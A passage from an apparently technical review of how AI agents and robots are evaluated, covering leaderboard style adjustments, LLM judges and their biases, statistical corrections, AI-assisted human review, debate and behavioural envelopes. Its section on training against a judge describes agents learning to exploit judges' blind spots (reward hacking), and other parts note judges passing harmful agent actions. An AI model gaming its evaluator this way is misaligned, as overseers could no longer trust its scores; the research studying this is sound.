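Severity corrections deal with differences between raters. Another kind of correction deals with features of the performance that sway most raters, such as the length of a chatbot's answer. On the public website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, describes how it added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

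$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\, x_{AB})$$

Here $x_{AB}$ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, relative to their combined length, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on votes. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text. The software estimates $\gamma$ together with the strengths, partly from whether the same AI model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's. If one model's answers were always longer by the same proportion, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether it won through length or quality.

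Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists. Scale AI later used a similar adjustment on its own leaderboard, where users compare answers in the middle of ordinary conversations. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Both adjustments moved some models several places:

| AI model | Leaderboard | Rank before | Rank after |
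|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SEAL Showdown, 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SEAL Showdown, 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | SEAL Showdown, 2025 | 6 | 3 |

Scale AI found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These figures don't isolate the effect of length, because better models may also write more. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users associated the wait with deeper thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

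The main objection to these adjustments is that style can be part of quality. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better, in which case adjusting for length removes some of the credit it deserves. Arena ran into a similar problem when it extended the method to emojis and tone in 2025. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them, which made a harsh tone part of the task.

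The raw ranking predicts which model's answers people will prefer as written, while the adjusted ranking estimates which they would prefer if the style were equal. A hospital might reasonably adjust nurses' ratings of a robot for its whining motor if the supplier is going to replace the motor. It should not adjust for speed, because slowing down near patients is part of what the nurses are supposed to judge.

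Some features, such as an answer's position on the screen, are easier to classify as sources of bias. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from comparisons that it inserted into ordinary chats. It found that users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so it added a term to correct for each bias. The correction for position is hard to object to because position has no bearing on an answer's quality. Arena has been more hesitant about style. In August 2025 it left its web search leaderboard unadjusted by default because style affected votes differently there. Its text leaderboard was adjusted for style by default in November 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

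Experiments can separate style from substance better than a regression on existing votes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and found that raters penalised factual errors less than excessive shortness or grammatical mistakes. Thoroughness can't explain a preference for false answers over short ones. An organiser could also show some raters a long version of an answer and others a short version with the same content. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason.

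### Finding the traits that raters reward

An analyst can adjust only for features that somebody has thought of. Length was an obvious candidate, but hardly anyone would have thought in advance to list mentions of goblins, which OpenAI's models at one point produced far too often because of flawed training. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) presents software that searches preference data for such traits. Users can test a ready-made list or let the software propose new traits through Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that turns a collection of choices into a short list of written principles that would explain them.

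The software starts with pairs of answers and a record of which one a person preferred. For each trait, a language model says which answer shows more of it, for example which is more confident. The software then compares these labels with the person's choices:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Here $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. The order of the answers is random, so chance agreement is 50%. A strength of 0.17 could therefore mean that every pair differs in the trait and people choose the answer with more of it 58.5% of the time. A negative strength means they tend to choose the answer with less of it.

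Findeis and colleagues applied this to 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena:

| Trait of the answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Longer | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident | 0.10 |
| More open about its limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| More evasive | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

The table doesn't prove that people care more about formatting than about truth. If both answers to most questions are correct, correctness has low relevance and cannot score highly, even if people reject almost every wrong answer they notice. The figures are also only correlations, so a trait may score highly because it often accompanies something else that people like.

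Experts preferred longer answers modestly less than non-experts did. In MultiPref, another collection, the strength of this preference was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both sets from non-experts and 0.38 for the AI model GPT-4-Turbo. Replacing the crowd with experts would therefore weaken the preference but not remove it. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial topics, people also favoured long and confident answers, but they preferred a more polite and less casual tone than Chatbot Arena's users did.

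The software can also compare two AI models. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Chatbot Arena's users were voting on an experimental version. Findeis and colleagues had the public version answer the same questions. In almost every pair, the experimental version's answer was longer (strength 0.97) and more enthusiastic (strength 0.95). Votes on the experimental version were therefore poor evidence about the model that people could download. When Arena adjusted for emojis and tone as well as formatting, the experimental version dropped in the ranking.

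Findeis presents this kind of search as a way to detect hidden biases, but its results don't show which traits are biases. People rewarded both length and factual correctness, and only someone who knows what the answers are for can decide that one of these is a bias.

### When all raters share a bias

If every nurse becomes stricter by 1 and every robot's ability rises by 1, the many-facet Rasch model predicts the same scores. *DRIVE-T* (2025) notes that analysts must impose a constraint to fit the model, and they commonly set the average severity to 0. The average rater then counts as unbiased by definition. A preference shared by all the nurses is just as hard to detect. If they all give extra credit to robots with a friendly face, the model treats that credit as ability.

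The Dawid-Skene algorithm can assign high confidence to a mistake that all the raters share. If a door hides a collision from all three nurses and they all accept the run, the algorithm estimates a 99% chance that the run is acceptable. More nurses watching from the same place would raise that estimate.

Finding a shared bias requires an outside standard. The nine AI models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study ranked comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings. When the researchers fitted the Rasch model to the AI ratings alone, they could see which AI models were stricter than the others, but not whether the whole group was too strict or too lenient. When they fixed the scale using ratings from 11,143 people, they found that all nine models flagged hateful features more readily than the median human rater. On the most extreme questions, about dehumanisation,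 violence and genocide, the models were generally more reluctant to flag comments than their overall tendency would suggest. The comparison doesn't establish whether the models or the people are right.

In a second example, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of AI models to find errors in English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. On 500 passages that also had human labels, the panel found 97.4% of the errors, but only 64.5% of the passages it flagged contained an error according to those labels. The individual models performed similarly, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed the false alarms. Difficult passages were overrepresented among the 500, so the error rates may not apply to the whole text. The boundary between a minor error and a legitimate translation is also partly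 a matter of judgement.

Groups of raters don't always differ in severity. *Judging the Judges*, presented in April 2026, found that a language model scoring school essays was about as severe overall as a human expert. But the researchers could tell only because they had the expert's scores.

The outside standard may be wrong. Han and colleagues warn that the "gold standards" used to train AI systems are often biased and almost always contain random errors. For questions of fact, the hospital could use contact sensors on the robot, or stage runs with a known fault and mix them in with the others. If its nurses accepted 10 of 100 runs with a staged collision, their true rate of missed collisions would probably lie between 6% and 17%. Sensors can't settle whether a robot passed too close for comfort, so the hospital would have to ask the patients the robot passed, who may have biases in common.

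## Automated judges and software that assists raters

A hospital could ask patients about a few dozen robot runs, but not about the thousands a supplier may record while improving its software. Automated judges can assess the rest by predicting the verdicts people would give. Other software helps people reach their own verdicts.

### A metric learned from ratings

*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) presents SN26, a learned metric for robots that move among people. Participants watched overhead videos, each with a description of the robot's task, and rated each one on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good"). The researchers kept 22 of the 49 participants, which left 4,402 rated trajectories. Most of the trajectories were simulated, partly because a simulated robot can collide with people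 without injuring them.

SN26 is a neural network that reads a trajectory one step at a time. At each step it receives the robot's position and speed, its distance from the nearest person, whether it has hit anything, and other measurements. A language model turns the job description into ten further numbers, such as how urgent the job is and how far the job would justify bumping into someone. After the last step, the network outputs a score from 0 to 1. SN26 was trained on people's scores, unlike the Navigation Turing Test classifiers, which were trained only to identify who was at the controls.

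On 211 new trajectories, SN26's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ones. The researchers also tested 16 hand-made measures, such as collisions and path efficiency, and none had a correlation larger than about 0.42 in either direction. This comparison favours SN26, because SN26 combines many of those measures while each measure was tested alone. Comparing SN26 with a simple weighted sum of the hand-made measures would have been fairer.

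SN26's scores differed from individual ratings by 0.16 on average. For the control videos, which many participants had rated, its scores differed from the average rating by only 0.05. Much of the 0.16 error therefore probably comes from differences between raters, which no metric that gives one score per video could predict.

The job description affects SN26's score. In a test with a robot fetching a fire extinguisher, SN26 gave the slowest speed a score close to zero on every route. For a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus, it marked down the highest speed. But leaving out the inputs for urgency raised the average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, while leaving out collisions raised it to 0.190. The training data covers only rooms 6 to 10 metres across, so the score for a run along a 20-metre hospital corridor would be a guess.

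The screening may have excluded people with unusual views. To stay in, participants had to answer all the control questions, score repeated videos similarly, and not differ too much from the average of the more consistent raters. The first two conditions remove careless people, but the third can also remove someone who rates consistently but differently from most, such as a person on crutches who gives a low score to every robot that passes within a metre. SN26 would then learn nothing from that person, and the correlation of 0.80 wouldn't show the omission because the test ratings came from the same screened group.

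### Language models as judges

A language model can act as a judge without training on ratings, because it can follow written instructions. The organiser supplies the task, the trajectory (as text, screenshots or both) and a rubric, and the model returns a verdict, usually with reasons. One version of GDPval, the test of professional work, uses such a grader. To calibrate the judge, the organiser should have people assess a random sample of the same cases and compare their verdicts with the model's.

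Calibrating an automated judge works best if people decide independently. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts, using exactly the information the judge had received. In *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026), four researchers instead saw the judge's scores and reasons, and called about 6% of the scores unreasonable. They would probably have disagreed more often if they had scored the work themselves first, because a plausible explanation is easy to accept.

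When human raters see only the information given to the automated judge, their ratings reveal its errors of judgement but not what it misses for lack of evidence. A hospital needs to know about both, so some of its nurses should watch the full video even if the judge reads only a log.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 trajectories of agents operating Android phones. Graduate students decided whether each agent had completed its task. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers tried six judging methods with five language models. Each of the 30 combinations matched the students' final verdicts in between 76% and 91% of cases.

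The most accurate combination used one of the simplest methods, which gave the model 48 small screenshots spread evenly over the run. Showing only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. More elaborate methods, such as first splitting the task into necessary steps, did not consistently do better.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes on trajectories that at least four of the five methods from earlier work misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such trajectories were successful runs that the judge rejected, often because the last screenshot no longer showed the success. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failed runs that the judge accepted, for example because it overlooked a condition such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot.

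An organiser can combine methods and choose how many must accept a run, which trades wrongly accepted failures against wrongly rejected successes. With GPT-5-mini, a rule that accepted a run when at least three of the six methods did caught 93.3% of the successes, and 90.0% of the runs it accepted were real successes. Requiring five votes raised the share of accepted runs that were real successes to 95.1%, but caught only 67.4% of the successes. A hospital screening for dangerous robots would want the stricter rule and could have nurses review the rejected runs.

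Automated judges tend to do well on narrow questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents on their users' personal preferences. Its judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. *ClawTrack* (2026) used a judge to score four aspects of an agent's conduct, with instructions to score each separately to limit the halo effect. The judge's kappa with the average of three people's scores was 0.85, compared with 0.87 among the three people.

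*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some narrow questions are still hard. Annotators labelled every step that agents took in 305 computer tasks, each with about nine subgoals. The table compares the most thorough judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second person. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, even if one is rare.

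| Question about each step | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it serve? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Does it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal feasible at all? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge labelled subgoals infeasible too rarely, in 5.1% of cases compared with the annotators' 15.3%. The same model did so in 9.7% of cases without any reasoning, so more reasoning made this error worse. The researchers suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than the other two questions, but that can explain only part of the gap, because two people agreed well on both. The judge was still far cheaper, at about $250 for the whole collection, whereas an annotator needed 5 to 20 hours for a single task.

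Judging whether an agent behaved safely is harder still, especially in less widely used languages. In Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government institutes tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for help with fraud, and others could lead the agent to leak private information. Depending on the language, the larger of two judge models disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

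The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges considered the request harmless. In others, the agent began a harmful job, then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. Better instructions could fix the second problem more easily than the first. People also disagreed about some tasks, such as whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the name, so not every discrepancy is the judge's mistake.

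The type of question made an even larger difference in JUDGE-BENCH, where Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 language models on the 20 collections of human judgements described earlier. GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.28 on categorical judgements and an average rank correlation of 0.50 on graded ones. Its kappa was 0.84 for deciding which of two answers followed an instruction, but −0.24, worse than chance, in one collection about whether a conversation was safe. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher, but the spread is still a good reason not to rely on a judge's results from one task when using it for another.

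For graded scores, every model also agreed more closely with lay raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that lay raters and language models may both rely on surface features, though they call this speculative. A hospital that calibrated its judge on visitors' ratings could therefore overestimate how well the judge would agree with the nurses.

### Position, length and family

Language models share some of the biases of human raters. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured two of these biases in 2023, using models that are now outdated. When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded 23 answers by repeating each answer's list in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, and two weaker models each did so in 91%.

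An organiser can easily deal with position bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as a draw. Length bias is harder to find by calibrating the judge against human raters, because people have it too, and a judge that shares their bias will agree with them closely.

A judge might also favour agents built on its own family of models. In their study of phone agents, Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing how often each judge accepted failed runs by its own family with the rates for other agents and other judges. The Qwen judge accepted its own family's failed runs 8.8 percentage points less often than expected. The GPT-5-mini judge showed no clear difference (+2.1 points, with a margin of error from −3.4 to +7.8).

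The evidence from *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, is weaker. A Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than an OpenAI judge did on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, but that is too few runs to tell a small bias from chance. Using a judge from another family is still a simple precaution, and the two judges whose persistent mistakes Wang and colleagues examined had only 22 of those mistakes in common.

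### Combining many automated verdicts with few human ones

Even a biased automated judge can help to measure an agent's overall acceptance rate. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 robot runs. Nurses and the judge then both assess a random sample of 500 runs of the same kind, and the nurses' acceptance rate is 8 percentage points lower than the judge's. Subtracting those 8 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

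Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the general formula for this method, known as prediction-powered inference:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's acceptance rate in the large set, and $m$ is the size of the human sample. $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the nurses' verdicts on run $j$ of that sample, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The sum measures how far the judge's acceptance rate exceeds the nurses' on the sample.

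Both samples contribute uncertainty. If they contain different runs, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y - Y)}{m}$$

where $n$ is the size of the large set. Suppose that in the sample of 500, the judge accepted 50 runs that the nurses rejected and rejected 10 that they accepted. The first term is then 0.21/10,000 = 0.00002, and the second is 0.1136/500 = 0.00023. Together they give a 95% margin of about 3.1 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 59% and 65%.

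With the nurses' 500 verdicts alone, the margin of error would have been 4.3 points. Reaching 3.1 without the judge would have taken about 950 verdicts, so the judge saved the nurses about 450 assessments. Having it assess a million more runs would barely reduce the margin, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

The saving depends on the judge's quality. If its verdicts were unrelated to the nurses', the formula would give a wider margin than the nurses' verdicts alone. A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, which the analyst chooses to minimize the margin. A useless judge gets a weight of 0, so the estimate uses only the human verdicts. In the example, the best weight is about 0.75, and the margin shrinks slightly to 2.9 points.

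An older method, the Rogan-Gladen correction, comes from medical testing. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of acceptable runs that it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of unacceptable runs that it rejects:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind with confidence intervals, and notes that an accurate enough judge can make the result more precise than human verdicts alone. With this correction, an organiser could measure $q_0$ and $q_1$ once and reuse them for other agents without asking people again.

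*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why this shortcut is dangerous. Suppose nurses would accept 60% of robot A's runs and 55% of robot B's. On A's runs, the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%, so it accepts 67%, and the correction recovers the true 60%. B moves so smoothly that the judge overlooks more of its faults, and specificity falls to 50%. The judge accepts 75% of B's runs, which the correction measured on A changes to 71%. B then appears to lead by 11 points when it is actually 5 points behind. The raw verdicts put B 8 points ahead, so the correction made the comparison worse.

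Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data. On biology questions from the exam collection MMLU-Pro, one judge accepted right answers from the model Qwen 2.5 about 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but the gap was only 9 points for Gemma 3. Reusing a calibration across models on these questions produced a confident result in the wrong direction. An organiser comparing two robots should therefore have people assess a random sample from each.

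None of these corrections shows which runs the judge got wrong. The hospital would know that about 62% of the runs were acceptable, but it couldn't give a supplier a reliable list of the other 38%.

### Software that helps people judge

Software can improve individual verdicts by pointing out possible flaws and letting a person decide. OpenAI tested this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model it had trained to criticise computer code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the combination still did not outperform the AI alone. The people mainly helped by filtering out false alarms.

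False alarms become a serious burden when real faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 robot runs contain a fault, and the software flags 90% of faulty runs and 10% of sound ones. It will flag 45 faulty runs and 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the flags are false. Nurses would soon learn that most flags are false, and might then dismiss a correct one.

The opposite danger is over-reliance, where people accept the software's advice even when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers. Compared with working alone, their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher on the questions the model got right, but not significantly higher on those it got wrong. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right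 and 61% when it was wrong, so they could only partly distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

Software assistance can still be worthwhile even when raters rely on it too much. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the legal requirements for a default judgment, a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The software was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement. Assisted reviewers caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following the mistakes they missed.

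Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a form of help that would avoid the trade-off. The task was to check whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI checker searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict, repeating the process 50 times for each sentence. The share of verdicts that agreed served as its confidence. The researchers accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people.

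| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Although the checker was more accurate overall, people could improve on its results because they did better where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences below the threshold, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. The researchers chose the threshold from those that worked best on these same sentences, so the combined figures may be slightly too high. A hospital could divide the work the same way, with nurses assessing only the runs on which repeated automated verdicts disagree.

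Raters relied too much on the checker when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better on sentences that the checker had judged correctly and no worse on the others. But as raters gained practice, even this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. An organiser would therefore have to keep testing whether the software helps.

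Two AI models can also debate a question, defending opposite answers while a person decides which is right. Each model is meant to expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments that tested this with 507 people. The questions covered unfamiliar topics in technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short arguments each, and then chose again.

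Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI advocate, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest, did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The starting figures are low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Even after the debate, participants did only moderately better than a coin toss. Combining several people's votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

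An earlier experiment with a more familiar subject had a similar result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single advocate moved it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advocate reduced accuracy most among people who already held mainstream scientific views, from 63.4% to 55.9%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes research in which more capable advocates made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often whether or not the advocates were right.

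These results favour debate over one-sided advice, but they don't show that debate works better than simply giving people the evidence. Debate also did not reliably help AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this fall could be due to chance.

### Training agents against a judge

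An automated judge usually becomes less accurate once developers use its verdicts to train agents, even though the judge itself doesn't change. As Goodhart's law predicts, training reinforces any behaviour the judge accepts, including behaviour it accepts by mistake, so agents produce more of the cases it gets wrong.

Suppose half of a robot's runs are acceptable, 49% have obvious faults, and 1% have faults that the judge can't detect. The judge accepts 51% of the runs, close to the true 50%, and catches 98% of the faulty ones. Training on the judge's verdicts then rewards acceptable runs and runs with undetected faults equally. If undetected faults are easier to produce, the robot might end up with 60% acceptable runs, 30% with undetected faults and 10% with obvious ones. The judge would then accept 90% of the runs and catch only a quarter of the faulty ones, which a calibration done before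 training would not reveal.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large learned judge as a stand-in for people and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then selected or trained for answers that a smaller judge scored highly. That judge's scores kept rising, while the scores from the stand-in rose at first and later fell. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the true improvement followed the curve

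$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ the damage from the judge's errors. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Larger judges could withstand more optimisation before quality fell, but they did not remove the problem.

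Agents that operate phones also learn less from a less accurate judge. Wang and colleagues trained the same agent with four sources of reward. With a rule-based checker that was right 94.6% of the time, the agent completed 54.6% of the easier tasks at its best. With a judge that was right 92.2% of the time, it completed 45.4%. With two other judges, each right 88.8% of the time, it completed 42.6% and 39.9%. The judge that produced the higher score of these two made fewer false acceptances, which directly reward bad behaviour. But the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The experiment doesn't measure whether the judges became less accurate during training.

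Using human judges or debate doesn't eliminate the problem. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students misjudged more of a model's programs after the model had been trained for approval. Carro and colleagues describe research in which models trained by debating in front of a weaker AI judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. They also mention another experiment in which training with debate led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training with an AI judge.

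To slow the decline, developers can have people rate new runs during training, then retrain the judge on the faults it missed. They should also keep a separate set of human ratings that never influences training. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that developers could train robots to score well on a good learned metric. If a supplier trained a robot this way using SN26, a hospital should disregard the robot's SN26 score and ask its nurses to rate new runs.

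## Defining the envelope of acceptable behaviour

Fresh ratings from nurses would show how good the robot's new runs are, but the hospital also has to decide which runs it will allow on a ward. It can't approve them one by one in advance because, as Foster explains in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), an AI agent works out its course of action as it goes along, whereas a conventional program carries out behaviour its developers specified. The hospital therefore needs a boundary that also covers runs nobody has anticipated.

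### From aircraft to dishwashers

Engineers have long drawn such boundaries for aircraft. A flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads at which an aircraft can fly safely. If it flies too slowly, its wings stop producing enough lift and it stalls. If it flies too fast or turns too sharply, its structure may fail.

These limits depend on one another. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight stalls at about 170 knots in a level turn with a 60-degree bank, because its wings then have to support twice its weight. It can safely fly straight at 150 knots or bank at 60 degrees at 200 knots, but it can't hold that bank at 150 knots. Separate limits on speed and bank that allowed both safe cases would also allow the unsafe one.

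Pilots may fly as they like inside the envelope, but manufacturers disagree about how firmly to keep them there. Airbus's computer-controlled airliners normally block commands that would exceed certain limits. The Boeing 777 makes the controls heavier near the limit but lets pilots exceed it if they apply enough force.

In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "envelopment" to mean building an environment around a machine's limited abilities. A dishwasher works well because it is a closed box designed for one job. A humanoid robot at the sink might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

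Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, applies Floridi's idea about when machines succeed to the question of when they are acceptable. He argues that people can use a machine without understanding how it decides, provided they know enough about its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries to keep it from doing harm. A program that classifies moles as malignant or harmless meets this condition because it receives only pictures of moles and can give only two answers.

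Envelopment changes the corridor as well as the robot. The hospital could mark off a lane for the robot or make deliveries only at night. But Robbins warns that an envelope may itself be unethical, and notes that roads fully adapted to driverless cars would have no pedestrians or cyclists. Similarly, closing the corridor to patients would make almost any robot safe, but patients need to use it.

### A formal definition

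In a given context $c$, the envelope is the set of trajectories that satisfy every hard limit and reach a minimum standard:

$$E(c) = \{\tau : h_j(\tau, c) \le 0 \text{ for every } j, \text{ and } q(\tau, c) \ge m(c)\}$$

Here $h_j$ measures how far trajectory $\tau$ exceeds hard limit $j$, so a positive value means a violation. The function $q$ measures overall quality, and $m$ is the lowest acceptable quality. The same definition works for single actions.

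Suppose the hospital forbids its mail robot to touch anyone and requires an average score of at least 3 out of 5 from the nurses. A run that scores 4.8 but brushes a patient's arm is outside the envelope, and so is a run that touches nobody but scores 2.

The envelope needs both conditions because a robot that never leaves its charging dock avoids touching anyone but does no work. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes a similar distinction between invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, which an agent must respect continuously, and transient goals, such as parking a car, which it can complete. The two distinctions do not match exactly, since Sifakis also counts keeping performance above a threshold as an invariant goal.

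For some tasks, experts can write the minimum standard in numbers, as engineers do when they define an adequate landing for the Cooper-Harper scale. For comfort in a corridor, $q$ has to come from raters or from a metric that predicts their scores. The raters' errors, including any they all share, then carry over to the envelope.

### Limits on states, actions and trajectories

A limit on states, such as a rule that the robot must never touch a person, applies at every moment. To respect it, the robot has to act before contact. A robot moving at speed $v$ that can brake at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is half a metre. If a patient is standing 40 centimetres ahead, the robot has not yet touched anyone, but braking can no longer prevent contact. A useful limit therefore covers speed and distance together.

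A limit on actions restricts what the agent may do in a given state. The robot may wait beside the nurses' station but may not open its medicine drawer until a nurse has shown a badge. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) discusses such limits for AI agents that do office work, and defines an action by who performs it, with which tool and when, as well as by its content. An agent may therefore be allowed to draft a message but not to send it.

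Other limits apply to whole trajectories. If the robot stops five times and delays somebody by three seconds each time, no single stop is a problem, but the 15-second total might be. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a firm that lets an employee draft payments and approve them, but not do both in the same workflow.

Risk also accumulates. An action with a 1% chance of causing harm may seem acceptable once, but if an agent repeats it 100 times and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful result is 63%.

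Engineers can often turn a limit on trajectories into a limit on states by adding a record of past events to the state. If the robot's state includes a running total of the delay it has caused, the rule becomes that this total must never exceed ten seconds.

### Written rules

The most direct way to define the envelope is to write down what the agent must and must not do. Everyone affected can then read the rules and object before the agent acts. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on AI, proposes three tests for a hard limit. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, any violation should be obviously unacceptable, and the limit should apply everywhere and at all times.

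Several limits that the article considers fail these tests. A ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. A ban on discrimination is not universal, because countries protect different groups. Even the ban on physically attacking people has a possible exception for lawful military use.

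The tests suit international rules better than hospital rules. A limit that applies only on one ward can still be absolute there. The test of clarity is harder to meet. A hospital can use contact sensors to enforce "never touch a patient", but not "never frighten a patient", which is closer to what it cares about. Replacing fear with a minimum distance makes the rule measurable, but still allows a robot to frighten a patient by approaching fast and stopping just outside that distance.

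### The spread of expert answers

When experts disagree, organisers can accept any answer that enough of them give. Medical schools use this idea in the script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues developed to assess reasoning in uncertain cases. A question might describe a man with chest pain whose doctor suspects a heart attack, then add that the pain gets worse when the man breathes in. The student rates how this changes the likelihood of a heart attack, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

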